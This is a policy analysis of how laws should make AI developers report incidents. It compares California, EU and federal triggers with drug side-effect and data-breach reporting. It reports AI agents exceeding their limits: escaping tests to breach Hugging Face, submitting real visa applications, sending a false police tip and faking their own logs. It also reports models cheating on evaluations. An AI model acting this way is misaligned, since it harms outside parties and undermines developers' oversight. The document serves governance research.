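The breach killed nobody, and Hugging Face stopped it within days, so it is hard to argue that it irreversibly disrupted infrastructure. Harm to property is more plausible, because the models took over computing resources and entered another company's live systems. The models may also have violated fundamental rights if they obtained personal data, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. In July it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data.

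There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers testing before release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, sets out the case that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that a company has no duty to report an incident involving a model it has never released. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model of this kind.

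Andrš (2026) argues the opposite in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, saying that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that courts use to interpret the Act, gives this view some support. It exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, but only if the process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A test that reaches another company's servers is hard to describe as purely internal.

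The Hugging Face breach doesn't resolve the dispute, because one of the two models was already public. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it owed no report. The dispute also matters for future incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend over models that escape from tests, and that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

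California's duty to report incidents is better than the EU's in that it also covers unreleased models. A drafter could combine this coverage with a harm threshold as low as the EU's, or lower.

### A milder event: the visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted forms to the US government by mistake. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

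Neither the state law nor the EU law clearly required Anthropic to report the incomplete visa applications. Under the state definition, the applications injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage. Hoefer's account contains no sign that the model tried to deceive Anthropic, and incomplete forms don't demonstrate a greater risk of mass death. Under the EU definition, they caused no serious harm to health, property or infrastructure and no obvious breach of anyone's rights.

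A second harmless event shows that the EU's reporting rules are unclear. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in May, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from it. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW found no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no such harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but another company might not.

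The visa applications do seem to meet the definition of a "control incident" that three US agencies published in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide for companies that train or test advanced agents, defines it as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either its operator's limits on the task or measures that ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and nobody has to be harmed. Hoefer considers the visa applications a good match. The main doubt is whether incomplete forms are "significant".

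A harm threshold makes reporting depend partly on luck. In July, another of Anthropic's test models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. If officers had acted on it and injured someone, the developer might have had to report a loss of control. As far as is known, nobody was hurt, so the state laws would not have required a report, even though the model's action would have been the same in both cases. To learn how often agents under test act on the real world, policymakers need reports of both outcomes.

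### Comparing five types of trigger

The table applies five types of trigger to the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications.

| Trigger | Existing or proposed example | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | State categories that require harm; EU serious incident | Not reportable in the states; reportable in the EU according to Bastians and Herbosch | Not reportable in the states; probably not in the EU |
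| Listed event types | State deception category | Not reportable according to California officials | Not reportable |
| Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary federal guidance | Covered | Probably covered |
| Unexpected and informative events | Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Covered | Probably covered |
| Periodic summaries | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Only if the company assesses the risk as catastrophic | Very unlikely to appear |

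A **harm threshold** keeps the number of reports low and focuses attention on events that have hurt someone. But Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to massive damage or loss of life gives the government little information that it and the public don't already have. A lower threshold, such as one serious injury, would produce more information but would still miss events in which a developer's safeguards failed and no one happened to be hurt.

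**Lists of event types** are easiest for companies to follow if each item describes something observable. "An agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system" is a better item than "an agent deceived its developer", because a company can check its logs for unauthorised access without investigating the model's intentions. But a list covers only what its drafters foresaw. California's legislators foresaw deception and loss of control, but did not provide for an agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone.

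**Near misses** include failures that caused no harm only because a safeguard worked or the developer was lucky. The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It also gives companies channels to tell the three agencies about such events. Hoefer cites research from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly.

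It is hard to decide what should count as a near miss. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the testing organisation METR that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead took a screenshot of a fake version. A law that required a separate report on every such attempt would overwhelm the receiving agency with reports of behaviour that researchers already know well.

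Arnold and Llerena's own proposal focuses on **unexpected and informative events**, with reporting based on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Their candidates include information that nobody expected, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Unlike a list, such a trigger could cover events that no drafter had imagined.

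A rule that covers only unexpected events would be hard to enforce. A company could avoid reporting an escape by saying that it had expected one, and if its models often escaped, that could be true. To address this, the agency could compare events with what the company has already published. If a developer's transparency report described a model as unable to get out of its test environment and the model then got out, the event would be unexpected by the developer's own account. The agency could check this without guessing what the company's staff had believed.

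Periodic summaries don't require anyone to decide whether a particular event qualifies, and they can cover routine behaviour that doesn't deserve individual reports. METR and other evaluators have argued that regular reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush a risk assessment just before a release.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries may become "bureaucratic sludge" because companies must file them even if nothing has changed. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to whatever assessments a company makes can encourage it to do fewer or less rigorous ones, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

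### How broad the trigger should be

One argument for a narrow trigger is that every report takes a company's staff away from other safety work. Another is that an agency that receives a thousand trivial reports may overlook an important one. A broad trigger can also discourage monitoring, because the companies that watch their models most closely will find the most to report. The California Office of Emergency Services defended the existing scope, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every cyber incident at an AI company. The Reason Foundation also favours a light law that leaves room for experimentation and bases later rules on demonstrated risks.

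The state is right that it does not need to hear about every cyber incident. Policymakers would learn nothing about AI models from the theft of an AI company's payroll records, for example. The federal guidance distinguishes incidents in which an AI system is the source of the problem from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. Drafters can use the same distinction to exclude the payroll theft and include the Hugging Face breach.

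The Reason Foundation wants to base rules on demonstrated risks, which also supports a broader reporting trigger than California's. A model's escape from a test environment demonstrates a risk. If a law excludes such events because nobody was hurt, legislators will have fewer demonstrated risks to base rules on.

The agency's staffing costs depend more on what counts as a single report than on whether an event must cause harm to be reportable. Suppose eight developers each file 60 reports of near misses a year, and the agency spends two hours on each report. The total is 960 hours, a little over half of one employee's 1,800-hour year. If the law counted every blocked attempt separately and each developer filed 10,000 reports instead, the agency would need about 89 employees. A state could afford the first arrangement but could not reasonably staff the second.

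The events of 2026 suggest that a broad trigger would also have given earlier warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. Under a near-miss rule with California's 15-day deadline, the state could have received a report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. An early report might have changed nothing, because the Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests. But the office could have warned other developers to check their own test environments.

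Such a warning can prompt other companies to check for similar failures. The Assembly's background paper says that Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An agency that received reports of these failures could prompt such reviews without waiting for a company to go public.

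Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the breadth of the trigger to the burden of the report. A law can ask for brief reports on a wide range of events and keep a narrow trigger for demanding ones. A drafter could apply this principle as follows:

- **Within 24 hours:** a short notice of any event that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Within 15 days:** a report on any theft of model weights, any case in which an agent acts on a real system that its developer did not mean it to reach, any falsification or disabling of monitoring by a model outside a test designed to elicit this, and any event that contradicts the developer's published risk assessment. None of these would require harm.
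- **Every three months:** counts of near misses that the developer contained, grouped by type.

The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the false police tip would all require a report within 15 days. The faked screenshot would appear only in the quarterly count. A company that found 20 visa applications with the same cause could describe them in one report.

The trigger covers a model's access to systems that the developer "did not mean it to reach" so that reporting doesn't depend on whether the model disobeyed its instructions. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, Google said that the model guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test. A trigger based on disobedience would invite a long argument about what the model believed. It is much easier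 to determine whether Google meant the test to reach those companies.

### How an undefined trigger can delay reporting

A drafter must also decide how much of the trigger to write into the statute. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) shows the risk of leaving too much to later rules. Congress required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. But Congress left CISA to define exactly which organisations and incidents the duty covered, and the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

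Congress passed the Act to give the government prompt information about cyberattacks. CISA published a proposed rule in 2024, but in June 2026, four years after the Act passed, Khan wrote that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which uses the term "critical safety incident" without settling its meaning.

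Reportable events should be easier to define in an AI law in one respect. CIRCIA applies across many industries with very different computer systems, whereas the state AI laws cover only a handful of large developers, and an agency could consult all of them in a few weeks. But cybersecurity specialists have decades of experience classifying intrusions, and nobody has comparable experience with loss of control. An agency that had to define it from scratch might take just as long.

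California avoided CIRCIA's delay by putting a complete definition in the statute. But the definition didn't cover the most important AI incident of the law's first year, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power to widen it. New York's office has more room to adapt because it can make rules, though it probably can't rewrite a definition the legislature has fixed.

A better statute would list the reportable events itself, put the list into effect on a fixed date, and let the agency add or remove events. Companies would then have to report even if the agency never finished a rule. Arnold and Llerena point out that some types of event will matter less once researchers understand them well. The agency could then take those events off the list for individual reports and include them in the quarterly counts instead.

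## Estimating how much goes unreported

Even under a well-drafted trigger, some reportable events never reach the agency, so it needs to estimate how many it is missing. Drug regulators face the same problem. US drug companies have had to report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1962, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a study by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues of how similar reporting could work for AI. Researchers have often checked these reports against hospital records and other sources, so there is good evidence on how many side effects go unreported and why.

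### How drug side-effect reporting works

Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a drug maker must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning of it. It reports all other events quarterly for three years after the drug's approval, then yearly. An event is "serious" if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient may have needed treatment to prevent one of these. It is "unexpected" if the drug's label does not list it. Because the label is public, companies and the FDA can agree on what counts as unexpected.

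Drug companies must review information from any source, including foreign reports and unpublished papers, and keep their records and raw data for ten years. Reportable events include those that nobody has linked to the drug, and under the rule a report need not be an admission that the drug did harm. If a company fails to report, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug, a far heavier penalty than a $1 million fine.

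Doctors and patients report voluntarily, either to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. The UK's Yellow Card scheme has a similar split between voluntary and mandatory reporting. *Pharmacovigilance following agreement of the Windsor Framework*, from the UK's medicines regulator (the MHRA), gives companies 15 days to submit serious reports and 90 days for others. Doctors have no comparable legal deadline, but the General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* says they "must" report serious suspected reactions.

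In the US, reports about drugs from all these people go into one database. In March 2026 the FDA launched a platform that combines it with databases for vaccines, devices and other products, which together received about 6 million reports a year. The platform does not change what companies must submit (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) reports that 32.8 million drug reports had accumulated by the day of the launch. Consumers had sent 48% of them, and almost all the rest were classed as coming from health professionals, a category that also includes manufacturers' submissions.

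A database this large can still be incomplete. Lakhan found that 38.5% of the reports lacked the patient's age. Yearly totals fell by 12% between 2022 and 2025, which Lakhan attributes to late reports and unfinished processing. An AI agency that publishes its first yearly summary soon after the year ends could mistake a similar lag for a real drop in incidents.

### How many side effects go unreported

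*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study used intensive data collection to find side effects, then checked how many had reached the ordinary reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

This range is a serious problem for estimating the number of events from reports. If 82% of events go unreported, each report represents about 5.6 events. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98% it represents 50. For an agency with 100 reports, the actual number of events could be anywhere from about 560 to 5,000.

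Hazell and Shakir found only partial support for the common assumption that reporting is much better for serious events. In five studies of general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies the rate for serious reactions was 95%. Nineteen studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug had a median of 85%.

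Even dramatic and unusual drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. A law that covers only grave AI incidents therefore can't assume that people will report them because they are grave.

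Later work on the US database found that the reporting rate also depends heavily on the drug. Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, divided the number of reports of each drug's known side effects by estimates of how much people used it, then compared the result with the rate they expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the side effect. For biologics, which are made from living cells, it ranged from 0.002% to more than 100%.

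A share above 100% means the comparison figure is wrong, and such shares also appear in UK data. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared Yellow Cards with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. The ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0% to 130%, and for fatal reactions from 7% to 168%. The hospital records must have missed some reactions too, or classified them differently. A study that treats hospital records as the complete count will therefore sometimes understate how many reactions go unreported.

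The MHRA's *An estimation of the degree of underreporting of drug adverse events* (2024) lists several factors that could explain why some drugs and reactions are reported more than others: the seriousness of the reaction, how easy it is to recognise, how widely people use the drug, and publicity. Reporting tends to be highest in a drug's first year or two on the market, and the MHRA believes that reactions missing from the label are more likely to be reported. But *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that previously unknown reactions took longer to reach the FDA, probably because doctors struggle to connect them with the drug.

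The MHRA has no overall estimate of underreporting. When a member of Parliament asked about two heart conditions, health minister Ahmed (2026) replied in *Heart Diseases* that reporting rates varied too much with the product, public interest and media attention. The regulator can instead repeat an analysis under a range of assumed reporting rates. An AI agency could reasonably do the same, since it will be even less able to defend a single figure.

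### Why clinicians don't report, and whether developers will

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies, nearly all of them surveys. The table lists the main reasons for underreporting, and its last column gives the average result across the studies that covered each reason.

| Reason for not reporting | Studies naming it, of 65 | Average share of respondents |
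|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what or how to report | 56 | 38% |
| Lack of time, interest or motivation | 55 | 33% |
| Belief that serious reactions are already known | 30 | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was responsible | 22 | 34% |
| No form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 18 | 24% |
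| No feedback on earlier reports | 6 | 29% |

The reasons people gave may not be the ones that mattered most. In one survey only 16% of those contacted replied, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't. People who don't file reports may well also skip surveys about reporting. Still, the main reasons changed little between the group's 2009 review and this one, even though training can address several of them. García-Abeijon and colleagues note that training increases reporting, but the effect fades.

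Doubt about causation should be a smaller obstacle for AI developers than for doctors. A doctor whose patient has three illnesses and takes five drugs may have to guess what caused a rash. A developer that keeps good logs can usually reconstruct what its agent did. It will more often be unsure whether the event meets the legal definition, as OpenAI could have been after the Hugging Face breach.

The belief that a problem is already known probably discourages reporting at AI companies, as it does in other fields. Engineers who watch models try to cheat on tests every week may not think the next attempt worth mentioning, even if it is the first to reach a real company's servers. Lack of time probably discourages reporting too, especially just before a release.

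Fear of liability is likely to be much stronger at AI companies than among clinicians. A clinician who reports a side effect mostly draws attention to another organisation's product, while an AI developer would be reporting a problem with its own and has commercial reasons to stay silent. The finding that 20% of clinicians mentioned lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how developers will behave.

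Reporting inside a developer can be split into two steps. An engineer has to notice something odd and tell a colleague, and then the company has to decide whether to tell the state. The engineer is in much the same position as a doctor, while the company resembles a drug manufacturer. The FDA requires drug manufacturers to have written procedures for receiving and evaluating reports of side effects. An AI law could require developers to have similar procedures for incidents, so that more of the incidents that engineers notice reach the legal department.

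For these reasons, the 94% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI developers. It mostly describes busy people who report voluntarily about someone else's product. Developers have a legal duty to report, better records and more to lose, and the clinical surveys can't show which of these differences will matter most.

### How publicity changes the count

**Stimulated reporting** is researchers' term for an increase in reports caused by attention rather than by a change in the number of events. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* distinguishes several patterns. In the "notoriety effect", people report a newly identified side effect more often. In the "spillover effect", they also report more about similar drugs. In the "Weber effect", reports surge just after a drug's launch and then decline.

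Some evidence suggests that publicity can greatly increase reporting. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Adverse event reporting by numbers* (2008) cites a study of statins that puts the bias from publicity at 500–600%, and argues that even this is too low because the study left out the period after one drug's recall. Once lawsuits begin, the manufacturer must treat each patient's complaint as a side-effect report and send it to the FDA. The MHRA expected unusually many reports about COVID-19 vaccines because it had campaigned for people to submit them, and reporting for all medicines has generally risen since the pandemic.

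Other studies find little or no immediate effect. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection* cites work by Hoffman suggesting that FDA safety alerts don't significantly change reporting, except for certain drugs. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, compared monthly reports on 11 substances for a year before and after European regulators put them on a list for closer monitoring. None of the substances showed an immediate jump, though reporting rose gradually afterwards.

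These findings are compatible. Most doctors probably never notice a routine alert, but many will notice a recall in the news that has led to thousands of lawsuits. The big AI incidents of 2026 were much more like the recall. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to look for old break-ins it had missed. A surge of reports from such searches reflects better detection, and an agency would be wrong to treat it as a rise in dangerous behaviour.

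A change in the share of events reported can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose developers report 10% of 200 events one year, and a scandal prompts them to report 30% of 150 events the next. Reports rise from 20 to 45 while events fall by a quarter. One simple check is to compare each event's date with the date of its report. If many of the new reports describe old events, companies have probably started looking harder.

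### What the records of AI medical devices look like

That check needs accurate dates, which are often missing from reports about medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so the duty covers some near misses.

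In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and linked them to AI devices. They found more gaps in these reports than in reports about medical devices generally.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
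| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Some of these gaps are hard to fill later. In one case, the maker of a blood glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help troubleshoot the device. In another, a manufacturer tried several times to reach the user and got no reply.

The classifications were also unreliable. Two of the 943 reports were marked as deaths, but in both the written description indicated that the device had not caused the death. Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's categories suit hardware better than AI. A diagnostic model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients, without having "malfunctioned" in the usual sense. An AI law that borrows its categories from older products could have the same problem.

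Two products, the glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these products are worse than the others, because they may sell more or their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A legislator who ranked AI developers by their number of incident reports could end up punishing the most honest company.

There are also signs that many problems never enter the database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of cleared AI devices had adverse event reports, while 5.8% had been recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a report in the US database nor a safety notice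 from regulators in 18 European countries. Some of these cases may not be reporting failures, because a company can recall a device before it hurts anyone. But an analyst who relied on both sources would have missed about half of the recalled devices.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

An agency can estimate how many events it has missed with **capture-recapture**, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

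Suppose an agency knows of 40 AI incidents and an independent database lists 50. Ten incidents appear on both lists. The agency therefore knew about 10 of the database's 50 incidents, or 20%. If it also knew about 20% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of 200. The general formula is:

**estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists**

Here that is 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200. Ten incidents appear on both lists, so the lists together contain 80 different incidents, and about 120 are missing from both.

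The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the ten matches. With eight matches it would be 250, and with 13 it would be about 154. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 300. The method is almost useless when the numbers are very small. If the agency has four reports, the database has five and one incident is on both lists, the estimate is 20. One more match would halve it, and with no matches there would be no estimate. This is another argument for a trigger that includes near misses.

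The two lists must also be independent, which means that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. The method most often fails here, because famous incidents tend to appear on every list while obscure ones may not appear on any.

| | Actual total | Agency | Database | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Obscure | 280 | 28 | 40 | 4 | 280 |
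| All together | 300 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 50 and 10, but the estimate of 200 is too low by a third, and the agency has seen 13% of incidents, not 20%. Separate estimates for famous and obscure incidents give the correct total in this example. In practice an agency could group incidents by severity or the amount of press coverage, though grouping will never remove all of the dependence.

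Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If companies report some incidents confidentially and these never leak, while journalists mostly uncover the ones that companies hid, the lists will overlap less than they would by chance. Poor matching also reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate, because two descriptions of one incident look like two incidents if the dates or names differ.

The figures from Ren and colleagues allow a real, if crude, calculation. Their table shows 52 devices with reports in the US database and 41 with European notices, including 16 with both. The formula gives 52 × 41 ÷ 16, or about 133 devices with problems, of which the US database had 39%. (Their text mentions 39 devices with European notices. Using that number would lower the total to about 127.)

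The recalls provide a rough check on this. Of the 43 recalled devices, 14 (33%) had reports in the US database, which is not far from 39%. But half of the devices on both lists were recalled, compared with under 3% of those on neither, so devices with the worst problems are probably more likely to appear on both lists. That means the true total is likely higher than 133. These figures also count devices rather than faults, so a device with one reported fault and 50 unreported ones would look fully covered.

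Capture-recapture can't count incidents that had no chance of appearing on either list. If an agent hides its actions from its developer, its victim and the press, comparing lists won't reveal the incident. The method is also hard to apply in California, because only the state could match the confidential incident reports against a public database, and the statute doesn't instruct it to.

### Other ways to check AI developers

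A **log audit** could find incidents that nobody reported. It is the nearest equivalent to the intensive monitoring behind Hazell and Shakir's figures. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tests in a year and reports 15 incidents. An auditor examines 1,000 tests chosen at random and finds six reportable incidents, which implies about 60 in all. The developer has reported about 25% of them. With only six incidents in the sample, the true total could plausibly be between 22 and 131, so the share reported could be between 11% and 68%. A larger sample would narrow the range.

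The auditor has to choose the tests, because a company could otherwise pick ones that are unlikely to reveal much. Agents can fake their own logs, as OpenAI's agents did, so the auditor would also want records that the agents could not change, such as logs from the network they used.

Employees can report incidents that their company chose not to disclose. Their reports won't give a reliable total, since staff at one company may feel much safer speaking up than staff at another. But a single credible account can show the agency where to look. The FDA plans to manage whistleblower submissions on the same platform as its side-effect reports, which should make the two easier to compare.

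**Reports from victims** are especially useful for incidents involving escaped agents, because the victim may disclose the incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. The agency can check whether a developer has filed a report matching each victim's. The share of victims' reports with a match is a direct, if imperfect, estimate of the share of such incidents that developers report.

However, victims may not know that an AI agent was involved or whose it was, and they may not bother to report the incident. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Only one in ten people report side effects, Healthcare Improvement Scotland warns* suggests that members of the public rarely use even a well-known reporting scheme. An agency would do best to seek reports from organisations that monitor their own systems, such as cloud providers and software hosts.

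Proposals for AI reporting generally combine several of these sources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting together, after finding that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It also suggests collecting some technical data automatically, so that this data would not depend on someone choosing to report it.

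Gailmard and colleagues also favour a mix, but to avoid swamping the agency, they would at first make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave milder ones to voluntary reports. But if developers report near misses as rarely as clinicians report drug side effects, the agency will receive about one in 17. It could still learn of new hazards from these reports, but it would need log audits or a second list of incidents to measure how common those hazards are.

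## Getting companies to report when fines are small

Log audits and reports from victims help an agency count unreported incidents. They also discourage companies from hiding incidents, because a company gains less by hiding one that it expects the state to learn of anyway. This matters a great deal under a low-penalty law, where the fine alone gives a company little reason to report.

### The choice to report

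A simple model shows how little. It follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which people weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Suppose a company has found an incident that it must report. Reporting has a cost, *C*, which includes staff time, bad publicity and lost customers. If the company conceals the incident instead, there is a chance *p* that the state finds out. The company then pays the fine, *F*, plus an extra cost, *K*, for having hidden the incident, such as a bigger scandal or the loss of customers who no longer trust it. A company that cares only about money will report if:

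**C < p × (F + K)**

Suppose a report would cost the company $5 million, the chance of discovery is 10%, and the fine is $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation. The expected fine is only $100,000. In millions of dollars, the condition becomes 5 < 0.1 × (1 + *K*), so reporting pays only if *K* is more than $49 million.

| Change to the example | Extra cost of exposed concealment needed |
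|---|---|
| None | $49 million |
| Five related false statements, each fined another $1 million | $44 million |
| Fine of $10 million | $40 million |
| Reporting costs $1 million | $9 million |
| 50% chance of discovery | $9 million |
| Reporting costs $1 million and a 50% chance of discovery | $1 million |

Restoring the $10 million maximum that California's legislators cut from the bill would therefore increase reporting much less than making reports cheaper or concealment harder. A law with small fines can still get companies to report, but it has to do so mainly by changing *C* and *p*.

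Penalties for false statements have an indirect effect in addition to the weak one shown in the table. A company that hides an incident may have to leave it out of four quarterly summaries and a transparency report, and more people then know about the incident because someone has to write and approve each document. If this raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 20%, the extra cost needed would fall from $44 million to $19 million. A law could also require a named executive to certify each summary, so that a person as well as the company has something to lose.

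Uber's case shows how large *K* can be. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million of its users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and told neither regulators nor the public for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the US states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation. But cases like Uber's can't be used to estimate *p*, because nobody knows how many companies hid a breach and were never caught.

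The model so far leaves out the company's liability for the incident itself. If the state or the victims can sue once they learn what happened, a company that reports faces this liability, *L*, for certain. A company that conceals faces it only if someone finds out. The condition becomes:

**C + (1 − p) × L < p × (F + K)**

If the chance of discovery is 10%, a $20 million liability raises the extra cost needed from $49 million to $229 million. With the same liability and a 90% chance of discovery, the extra cost needed is only about $7 million. Fear of lawsuits therefore most discourages companies from reporting incidents that outsiders would probably never notice. Governments need these reports most because they have no other way to learn of the events.

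Real companies don't know *p*, and many obey the law without calculating anything. The people who decide may also care more about their own careers than about the company's expected losses. Still, the model fits some differences between reporting systems. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems receive 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The median study of drug side effects found that only 6% reached the ordinary reporting system. Nobody is to blame when a bird hits an aircraft, so the airline loses little by reporting it, and the damage is hard to hide.

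### Data-breach notification

California's data-breach law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the US to make companies announce that they had lost people's personal data. Every other state has since passed one. A company must generally tell the people affected, and many states also require it to tell the attorney general.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company must notify its national data protection authority of a data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It can supply missing details later, in stages. If the risk to people is high, the company must tell them too. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, and the authority can inspect that record. The maximum fine for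 breaking these rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline runs from the company's decision rather than from the discovery of the incident, so a slow decision delays the disclosure. To limit this, the rule requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay".

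Researchers have mostly asked whether state breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated the effect using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 and differences in when states adopted their laws. They found that a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, this is at most about 2% of the total.

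The result is also fragile. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes an early draft in which the same researchers found "no statistically significant effect". More than a decade later, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes whether these laws work as far from settled. One difficulty is that the data come from victims' complaints. A letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and complain, which would hide part of any real fall in theft.

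Averages may also hide differences between good and bad laws. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared the laws by their features, including whether companies had to notify regulators. Wei and Heim report that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to notify the state attorney general. They also report a 13.1% fall in states that closed a loophole for encrypted data. In states with the loophole, companies did not report breaches of encrypted data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. So requiring companies to notify a regulator with enforcement powers may influence them more than requiring them to notify customers, and companies will use any exemption the law gives them.

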